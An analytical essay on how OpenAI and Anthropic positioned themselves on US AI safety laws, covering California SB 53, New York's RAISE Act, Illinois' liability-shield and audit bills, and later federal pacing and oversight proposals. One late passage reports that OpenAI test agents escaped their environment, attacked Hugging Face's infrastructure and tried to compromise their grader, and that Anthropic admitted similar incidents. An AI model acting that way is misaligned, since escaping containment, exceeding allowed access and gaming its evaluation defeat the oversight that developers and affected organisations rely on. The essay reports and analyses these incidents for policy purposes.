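OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act after Governor Hochul signed it. They told the New York Times that similar rules in two large states were good for policy overall. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single national standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the two laws should inspire Congress to build on them, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

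These statements endorsed the negotiated version, which had lower penalties and no release ban. They don't show that either company would have accepted the bill legislators passed in June. OpenAI's position is also harder to judge because its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC that targeted Bores over the earlier version.

### Does codifying existing practice constrain anyone?

The laws' supporters did not claim that the duties were new. Wiener's office said in a press release that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. On this view, the law mainly requires more of the developers that lag behind and keeps the others from weakening their practices.

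That second effect is weaker than it sounds. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, which SB 53 would have allowed. The $1 million penalty is also small, equal to about 23 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, though penalties for several violations could add up and a lawsuit would cause some embarrassment.

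SB 53 does constrain a company that leaves a commitment in its written policy but doesn't follow it. The first public allegation of this kind came in February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework required extra safeguards for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it intended those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods.

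OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Calvin also read the documents and wrote in a post on X, which Nolan quoted, that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. He and Johnston were already in dispute with OpenAI by then, but the argument depends on the text of a published document, which anyone can check.

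Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety rules would at worst have broken a promise, but now it may also be violating the law. OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own rules after a watchdog questioned its compliance. The law's weakness is that developers write these rules themselves, can word them loosely, and can be sued only by the Attorney General. An independent auditor would have checked OpenAI's compliance without waiting for a watchdog to question it.

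SB 53 also imposes at least one duty with no close equivalent in the companies' public practice. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Companies' published reports had focused on models they were releasing, but a developer may use a more capable model in its own research for months before anyone outside sees it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave this as the reason for the rule, since the most serious risks may appear well before release.

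Developers must submit the summaries every three months by default, but they may specify another "reasonable" schedule. The summaries are exempt from public-records law, and the state's annual report will cover incidents but not the summaries, so the public may never learn what they contain. The duty applies to "any assessment", so a company has some control over how much it must summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses internal use.

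Even so, this rule requires companies to give a government body regular reports of information they could previously keep private. A materially false summary could expose the company to a penalty. The trade groups objected to this duty in particular, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that the state might leak the contents. Their objection is reasonable evidence that the duty burdens companies. The duty was also worth having, because the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were under internal testing at OpenAI, and the break-in may not have counted as a reportable loss of control because the law requires an injury.

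In its endorsement, Anthropic listed these confidential summaries among requirements that would "formalize practices" it and others already followed. That was an overstatement about the summaries, but it means Anthropic knowingly accepted the duty. In December, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

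### The five questions

In California, Anthropic's letter to the Assembly committee was almost identical to its public announcement. In both, it supported a specific state bill but preferred federal law. OpenAI also argued openly for harmonisation, and in its letter to Newsom it asked for what its public post described. Its later favourable comments on both laws are consistent with that letter only because neither law required it to change much. Google and Meta left most of the public argument to their trade associations.

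The letters are good evidence of what Anthropic and OpenAI requested on SB 53. For RAISE, the only public record from either company is Clark's remarks and the statements after Hochul signed the bill. Anything they told her staff between June and December remains private.

Anthropic's suggestions on SB 53 would have strengthened the bill, but Anthropic offered them as ideas for the future and did not make its support depend on them. OpenAI's proposal would have weakened the bill for any developer able to sign an alternative agreement, and OpenAI already qualified. CCIA and its allies also asked for weaker requirements, except in their vague complaint that the law ignored dangerous models from small companies.

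Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which by its own account required little beyond its existing practice. The law's internal-use summaries, whistleblower rules and possible penalties went somewhat further. OpenAI asked California to accept commitments the company had already made. Both companies endorsed the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents in New York's RAISE Act, which was stricter than California's. Anthropic had objected to the same deadline in California's SB 1047 a year earlier.

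SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 without the exemption OpenAI had sought. RAISE takes effect a year later, with smaller penalties than New York's legislators had approved and a regulator that California lacks. By August 2026, OpenAI was calling SB 53 an "important foundation" and asking California to add safeguards to it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

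## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield and a law requiring audits

California's and New York's laws did not settle who pays after an AI disaster or whether an outsider checks what developers say about their own safety work. Illinois legislators took up both questions in the spring of 2026. OpenAI testified for SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters, and Anthropic opposed it. A month later, both companies supported SB 315, which requires annual independent audits.

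### What SB 3444 offered developers

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that such a model caused or "materially enabled". The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Some press accounts, including *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), list making such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill's wording, a weapon that caused no injury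 or damage would not have counted.

A developer could not be held liable for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and had published a summary of its safety tests. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. It needed neither document for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

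The bill also let a developer with a similar protocol qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by agreeing to let a US federal agency test its models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had recommended almost the same two routes to Governor Newsom in August 2025, but as ways to satisfy a California disclosure law rather than to earn immunity from lawsuits. The overlap suggests that OpenAI's ideas influenced the bill, but it doesn't prove that the company helped draft it.

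Developers could also have qualified for the liability shield by complying with another state's "substantially similar" rules. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, so a developer that obeyed it could probably have gained protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

### One disaster under two sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows what the shield would have changed. A developer tests whether its model helps people make biological weapons, publishes its protocol and results, and releases the model. A researcher then reports an easy way to bypass the model's refusals, but nobody reads the report for two months. During that time, a man with almost no money uses the method to get help making a biological agent, and he kills 120 people with it.

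Under ordinary negligence law, the families could sue the developer, but they would have to prove that it owed the victims a duty of care, that leaving the report unread fell below reasonable care, and that the delay contributed to the deaths. The developer would argue that the killer's crime was the real cause, or that he could have found the same help elsewhere. Courts have little experience with such claims, and the families might lose. But the developer would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Illinois senators that three leading developers had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. If the families won, the developer and its insurers would pay some or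 all of the damages.

Under SB 3444 the developer would pay nothing. It had followed its protocol up to the release, and leaving a report unread is careless but probably not reckless. The families could still sue the killer, who could not pay, so the families, their insurers and taxpayers would bear the cost.

| Change to the invented case | SB 3444 | Ordinary negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| None: 120 dead, careless developer | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays if the families prove their case |
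| Only 90 dead or seriously injured, and damage under $1bn | No shield; ordinary law applies | Developer pays if the families prove their case |
| Managers read the report and knowingly ignored it | No shield if a court finds this reckless | Developer pays, perhaps with punitive damages |
| Developer broke a promise in its protocol to monitor use after release | Shield holds unless this was reckless | The broken promise helps to prove carelessness |
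| Developer took every reasonable precaution | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays nothing, unless a court applies strict liability |
| The model was too small to be a frontier model | No shield; ordinary law applies | Developer pays if the families prove their case |

The shield would therefore have applied only to disasters above a certain size. A careless developer might have owed damages for 90 deaths but nothing for 120. The shield would also have favoured the largest developers, because a start-up whose smaller model contributed to the same disaster would have had no protection.

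Strict liability (fifth row) makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that fault typically doesn't matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities. Whether courts would treat AI development as one of those activities is uncertain, but SB 3444 would have settled the question in developers' favour by protecting even negligent ones.

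US law limits what nuclear plant owners owe after an accident, which supporters of a shield could cite as a precedent, but it also subjects the owners to strict liability, heavy regulation and compulsory insurance. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that industry-funded insurance pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. SB 3444 would have created no fund and required no insurance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance instead, because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

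### OpenAI's reasons for supporting it

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. She warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and argued that state laws could be useful if they moved towards harmonisation with federal rules. Jamie Radice, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI supported approaches that reduced serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

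These reasons support uniform rules and wide access to AI, but they don't explain why victims of a negligent developer should be unable to sue it. Illinois didn't require developers to publish safety protocols, and the shield would have given them a reason to, which would have been a better argument for it. But SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish theirs, and OpenAI had published its own voluntarily since 2023, so Illinois would have given up a great deal for documents that were already public. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who works with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" for a very weak requirement.

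SB 3444 was consistent with OpenAI's earlier lobbying. In March 2025 the company had asked the Trump administration for protection from liability in return for voluntary work with a federal agency, and the bill offered a similar exchange at state level.

### Anthropic's opposition and SB 3261

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations in the US, told Munis that a transparency law should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This matched the company's 2024 proposal in California to make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in its liability, so that a weak protocol would count against the developer in court. Under SB 3444, a developer could have stayed out of court by publishing even a weak protocol.

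Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, a bill by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat. It would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and created a system for reporting incidents to the attorney general. The bill covered frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot developers with at least $25 million, according to Cutinello of The Daily Line. Munis reported that developers would also have been liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

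The House version, HB 4705, was titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It included outside audits of large frontier developers, whistleblower protection and civil penalties. Anthropic supported this bill as well, so it was backing compulsory audits in Illinois before SB 315 took its final form. In 2025 it had endorsed SB 53, which did not require audits. The child-safety rules would probably have affected OpenAI more, because ChatGPT has far more consumer users, but the audits would have applied to both companies.

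Neither SB 3444 nor SB 3261 became law. Cunningham told Politico in April that the final version of his bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. Secure AI, which was campaigning against the bill, publicised a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though "exempting" is an unfavourable way to describe a conditional shield. SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after senators passed SB 315.

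By then, Edly-Allen had set aside SB 3261. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), she said she switched bills because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in negotiations. SB 315 left out the child-protection rules that Anthropic had supported, and it is not public who objected to them.

### What SB 315 requires

SB 315 started in January 2025 as a bill on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Edly-Allen filed an amendment replacing the whole text on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 to 5, and the House passed it unanimously before the end of the month. Most of the bargaining had already happened in private. Moore reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took part and had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital.

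Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July. The act largely follows the laws in California and New York. Its size thresholds and most of its duties on safety protocols and risk assessments are the same. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury.

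From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties on protocols and disclosure, describes any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners failed to get an audit requirement into either earlier law; New York's legislators removed it before passing the RAISE Act.

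Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect them, and private citizens cannot sue over a breach of the Act. Developers can still face other lawsuits, because Section 30 preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law". In the hypothetical case, the families could still sue for negligence and use the developer's published protocol and the auditor's report as evidence. Under SB 3444, their case could have ended if the developer had followed a protocol before release.

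### The amendments and who wanted them

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, already contained the audit requirement. Legislators changed it considerably before the Senate vote.

| Provision | Text of 11 May | Law as signed | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 | Relieving |
| Duty to publish a protocol | No delay | From 2028 | Relieving |
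| Choice of auditor | No rules on competence or independence | Must be competent, with no financial interest in the developer and no fee tied to the result | Constraining |
| What the auditor reports | Any instance of non-compliance | Substantial compliance and material deviations | Relieving |
| Security rules for auditors | None | Developer may ban copying and restrict note-taking | Relieving |
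| State's access to the audit report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions also for trade secrets and security | Relieving |
| Federal rules that can replace the state's | Equivalent incident reporting | Equivalent reporting and equivalent audits | Constraining |
| Registration and fees | None | Annual statement, and a share of the state's costs | Constraining |
| Private lawsuits under the Act | Not mentioned | Explicitly ruled out | Relieving |
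| City and county rules on frontier models | Not mentioned | Barred | Relieving |

Capitol News Illinois reported that the amendments followed recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but did not say who had asked for each change. The rules on auditors address a complaint from the Republican leader, John Curran, who said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the audits. Anthropic may have wanted those rules too, since it had criticised unclear audit standards in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. It was also worried about leaks of trade secrets at the time, so it could plausibly have asked for the wider redactions, but so could other developers.

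The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 19 May specified that a company would not count as the frontier developer of a version of its model that an unrelated person had modified. This would have suited companies such as Meta that let others download and change their models. The clause was removed within days and is not in the signed law.

The amendments delayed the audits and made them more private, but also more independent. The earlier text had no rules on independence, so a developer could have hired a firm that it partly owned. The state's reduced access is the most serious weakness, because the attorney general, who has to decide whether to sue, may now receive a report from which the developer has removed material that it considers a trade secret.

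### The trade groups' objections

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected after the amendments. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators on 20 May that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certification. NetChoice, another technology trade association, went further six days later. Its written testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), argued that companies could not hire "non-existent auditors" to apply standards that nobody had written, and asked legislators to remove the audits or first study whether they were feasible.

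Auditors are in short supply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. But the law gives companies almost 18 months from its signing to find auditors. Auditors can also check much of a protocol without a national standard. For example, if a developer promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can look for the test records. Judging whether the tests were good enough would require agreed standards, but the law doesn't clearly ask auditors to make that judgment.

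Bos's other criticisms are weaker because the signed law does not contain the provisions she attacked, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk and a definition of child safety risk. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive requirement for firms with few lawyers. The audits apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but he doubted that this threshold would keep excluding smaller firms as AI companies grow.

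OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315 despite these objections, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Their support undermines the claim that the audits are impossible, since both companies will have to undergo them.

### Were OpenAI's two positions consistent?

OpenAI made the same argument for both bills, that states should align their rules until Congress acts. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Niedermeyer told senators in April that Illinois, California and New York could together set a "de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the US AI market. In May, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, repeated the argument when she endorsed SB 315. MultiState reported that the company called this approach "reverse federalism".

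However, OpenAI's wish for Illinois to match California and New York doesn't explain the liability shield that SB 3444 would have created, because neither state had one. The bill also had no penalties for failing to publish, although an OpenAI spokesperson told Politico in April that the company wanted penalties similar to those in the two states.

A company can consistently support both a transparency law and protection from lawsuits, and Illinois could have passed both bills. The sequence of events suggests that OpenAI preferred the liability shield, SB 3444, but accepted SB 315 when the shield had little chance of passing. By mid-April SB 3444's own sponsor doubted that its main provision would survive, and OpenAI endorsed SB 315 a month later. OpenAI may instead have changed its mind about accountability. Publicly withdrawing its support for SB 3444, or opposing similar shields in other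 states, would be much stronger evidence of that than endorsing a popular bill that was about to pass.

Still, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 without getting the exemption it had sought a year earlier. Lehane had wanted California to accept a voluntary federal testing agreement in place of its own rules. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if that substitute requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits.

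### Audits and liability as constraints

Under SB 315, auditors check whether a company has kept its own promises. Wisor, who helped to shape the law and supports it, told Dougherty that a company could promise to do four things, do them, get the auditor's confirmation and still release something risky. As in California, the developer can also rewrite its protocol. Detailed promises are easier to break than vague ones, so audits might encourage companies to write vaguer protocols.

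The audits have other limits. Developers choose and pay their auditors, and a firm that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even though its fee can't depend on the result. A bad report doesn't stop a release. The largest penalty is $3 million, a little more than OpenAI took in per hour in early 2026.

Even so, an auditor would be useful in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safeguards. The watchdog had only published documents to work from, whereas an auditor could have read the internal records to see how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the rule before anyone complained.

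In a liability suit, a court considers what a reasonable developer would have done, so a company can't avoid liability by promising little. Damages can also be hundreds of times larger than SB 315's penalties. But a lawsuit comes after people have died, while audits happen every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. The families may also be unable to prove what caused the deaths, and a company can't pay more than it has.

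Liability and audits work better together. The possibility of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to write a good safety protocol, and an audit gives it a reason to follow it. SB 315 requires audits and leaves companies open to lawsuits. SB 3444 would have removed the threat of negligence suits for the largest disasters without requiring audits. For a developer that wanted to limit its costs, the failure of the liability shield probably mattered far more than the new audit requirement.

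### The five questions

OpenAI openly supported both SB 3444, the liability shield, and SB 315, the audit law, so its public and lobbying positions matched on each, though what it asked for in the private talks on SB 315 is unknown. Illinois enacted only SB 315. SB 3444 would have been a relieving rule compared with existing law, and partly an entrenching one, since only developers of the largest models would have qualified. It would have required almost nothing that OpenAI did not already do. SB 315 gives OpenAI a new duty to let an outsider audit its compliance every year. Altman had proposed independent audits to the US Senate in 2023, and SB 315 was the first state law requiring them that OpenAI backed.

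**Anthropic** publicly opposed the shield, consistent with its 2024 argument for liability. It supported audits and child-safety duties in HB 4705, then accepted SB 315 without the child-safety rules. It is the only developer named as seeking amendments to SB 315, and the amendments strengthened the audits in some ways and weakened them in others. The requests haven't been published, so it's uncertain which changes were Anthropic's. The audits went beyond the existing practice of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But three months after the signing, Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would probably have overridden the Illinois audits. Anthropic later promised to revise the draft. The Illinois law is still due to take full effect in 2028.

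## Rules the companies asked for after the security incidents of 2026

While Illinois was finishing its audit law, the federal government began to intervene in the release of individual models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials could examine frontier models before their public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That month the government also halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to a Financial Times report relayed by PYMNTS, and delayed an OpenAI model. By July, federal rules on releasing new models were among the main subjects of the companies' lobbying.

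In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the closed environment of a hacking test. Roughly 95 percent ran an unreleased research model. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and agents tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic admitted to similar incidents in poorly filtered test environments, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission later sent both companies civil demands for information about safety incidents and privacy, Infobae reported.

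The incidents gave the companies a reason to want binding rules and a reason to be seen asking for them. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives, but the details of each proposal help, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to name an enforcer or a sanction.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI argued in June that the federal government should be required to evaluate the most capable models before release, but that regulators should not decide whether a company could release them. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) describes this as a middle ground. Under this approach, testers who found a serious danger would have had no power to stop the launch. The framework Anthropic published that month would have let governments block dangerous deployments.

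In late August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's transparency law, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the motive. One proposed rule would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model in development or testing got past the organisation's security controls without permission and reached or damaged its protected systems or confidential information.

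OpenAI's rule would fill a gap, because the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable under SB 53. The rule would have required the company to notify Hugging Face in writing, whether or not anyone was hurt.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned. He wanted common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, which violates people's intentions or the limits they set, and show that their safeguards work.

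The duties would fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, a group that clearly includes OpenAI. Start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier would be exempt. Lehane also warned against turning safety law into a restriction on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Lehane named no agency to enforce these duties and no penalty for breaking them. He said governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", which went further than OpenAI had in June, but he didn't say who could order a company to stop. In the same post, he described OpenAI's own safety framework as what requires it to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requirements. The only gate in Lehane's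 post is OpenAI's own alignment check before wider internal use of its Astra model.

Lehane did not endorse a bill, although the FRONTIER Act, which had been before the House since July, already contained duties much like those he described. He wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that raised the bar. That wording left OpenAI free to oppose any particular bill, but a company that was still negotiating might have written the same thing.

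OpenAI's later statements still didn't explain how rules would be enforced. On 21 September, the company's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for safeguards to be in place before AI crossed each new capability threshold. They gave no number for any threshold and named no statute or enforcer.

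### Amodei's proposals on pacing

Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed the idea at the time. Amodei developed it on 12 September in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that safety research was not keeping up. He did not want to halt development.

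He proposed three steps. First, companies would host outside evaluators and give them nearly as much access as employees, an arrangement he borrowed from banking, where federal supervisors work inside the largest banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have to meet safety requirements before its developer went further. Limits might also cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement with China.

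The plan began with voluntary action, but Amodei wrote that the most effective way to slow down was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Such a law would also cover companies that refused to cooperate.

Other chief executives answered within hours. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the idea, and did not list Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the supporters. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

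Of these replies, only Altman's came with a commitment that would change how his company worked. Musk's three words cost him nothing.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The most detailed outline of these principles comes from a hostile blog post, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Its account of the speed limit and the evaluators agrees with those in *Anthropic: Καθυστερεί η προεκπαίδευση του νέου μοντέλου* (2026), from the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, and Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, which rely on the essay and on Politico.

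Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test it for biological and cybersecurity dangers and for loss of control. The government could follow a defined procedure to block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. An agency would also set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and could hold back a model that crossed a threshold without meeting them, even if it posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggested CAISI, the federal body that tests models under voluntary agreements, for this role. It would need new legal powers.

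The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The agency could extend the period. Amodei compared the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Safety work would probably be exempt, but the exemption could be hard to police because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

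### Enforcement in each proposal

The table compares the public proposals with two documents that the companies signed or wrote in the same months, the White House accord and the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcer | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Federal evaluation before release | Federal evaluators | No power to stop release |
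| OpenAI, 9 September | Testing, outside assessment, monitoring, incident reports, notice to victims | Not named | Not stated |
| Amodei, 12 September | Embedded evaluators; limits tied to capability | Companies at first, then government | Further work waits until the model meets the requirements |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | The companies themselves | No legal consequence |
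| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Testing, evaluation, incident reports | Commerce Department | Suspension order, under a demanding test |
| Amodei, 30 November | Risk assessment, licensed testing, embedded evaluators, waiting period | An agency such as CAISI | Agency may block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Safeguards before each threshold of capability | Not named | Not stated |

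Amodei's November outline is the strictest proposal from either company since 2023, and comes close to the licensing Altman proposed to the Senate that year. It is much stricter than the bill Anthropic was showing to congressional offices about six weeks earlier. That bill let evaluators certify themselves, even though Amodei had publicly compared evaluators in September to bank supervisors, who don't certify themselves.

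Amodei had reason to care about how the government blocks a model, because in June it had used export controls, which were designed for something else, to suspend Anthropic's models. An agency with defined thresholds would be more predictable. Anthropic could want such a law to protect itself from arbitrary decisions and also be sincere about safety.

### The third-quarter filings and the California bills

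OpenAI's lobbying report for July to September matched its September post better than its earlier reports had matched its public agenda. Two of the topics it listed, cybersecurity evaluations and safety oversight, are also in Lehane's post. A third, antitrust protection for competitors that share information, is not. Lehane did say OpenAI wanted to work with other developers on industry standards, which is the kind of work the protection would cover.

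As usual, the report doesn't show which side OpenAI took. Infobae's and UA.News's accounts of Anthropic's report for the quarter don't mention an antitrust waiver, but neither reproduces the whole list, and Amodei asked for a waiver only 18 days before the quarter ended.

The same day Lehane published his post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. Two of them dealt with independent checks on AI companies. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence, transparency and accountability.

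Trade groups had objected to Illinois's new audit law, arguing that qualified auditors and agreed standards did not exist. Designating assessors and regulating auditors would answer much of that objection. The bills could therefore make it harder for OpenAI to escape an existing duty, which makes them more useful than their text alone suggests.

As Lehane described them, though, three of the four bills put their main duties on parties other than OpenAI. SB 813 deals with assessors and AB 1405 with auditors. AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment to follow federal screening standards. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes AB 1864 as a rule for AI models, which is wrong if Lehane's summary is accurate. Only SB 1119, on chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers,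 would plainly bind OpenAI, requiring age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Being open about such changes makes a company's record easier to follow. He was less careful when he listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", since in August 2025 he had asked Newsom to exempt companies like OpenAI from California's rules if they signed other agreements. He also wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, so SB 813 was its second choice.

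### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, it is voluntary. The document fits on one page. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
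- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix what doesn't;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company picks its own auditor, who checks the controls the company designed. Illinois's audits have the same weakness, but Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and allows the attorney general to sue. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

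Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw it as a move in the opposite direction from his June order, which had let officials see models before release. In October the president set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, around early February 2027.

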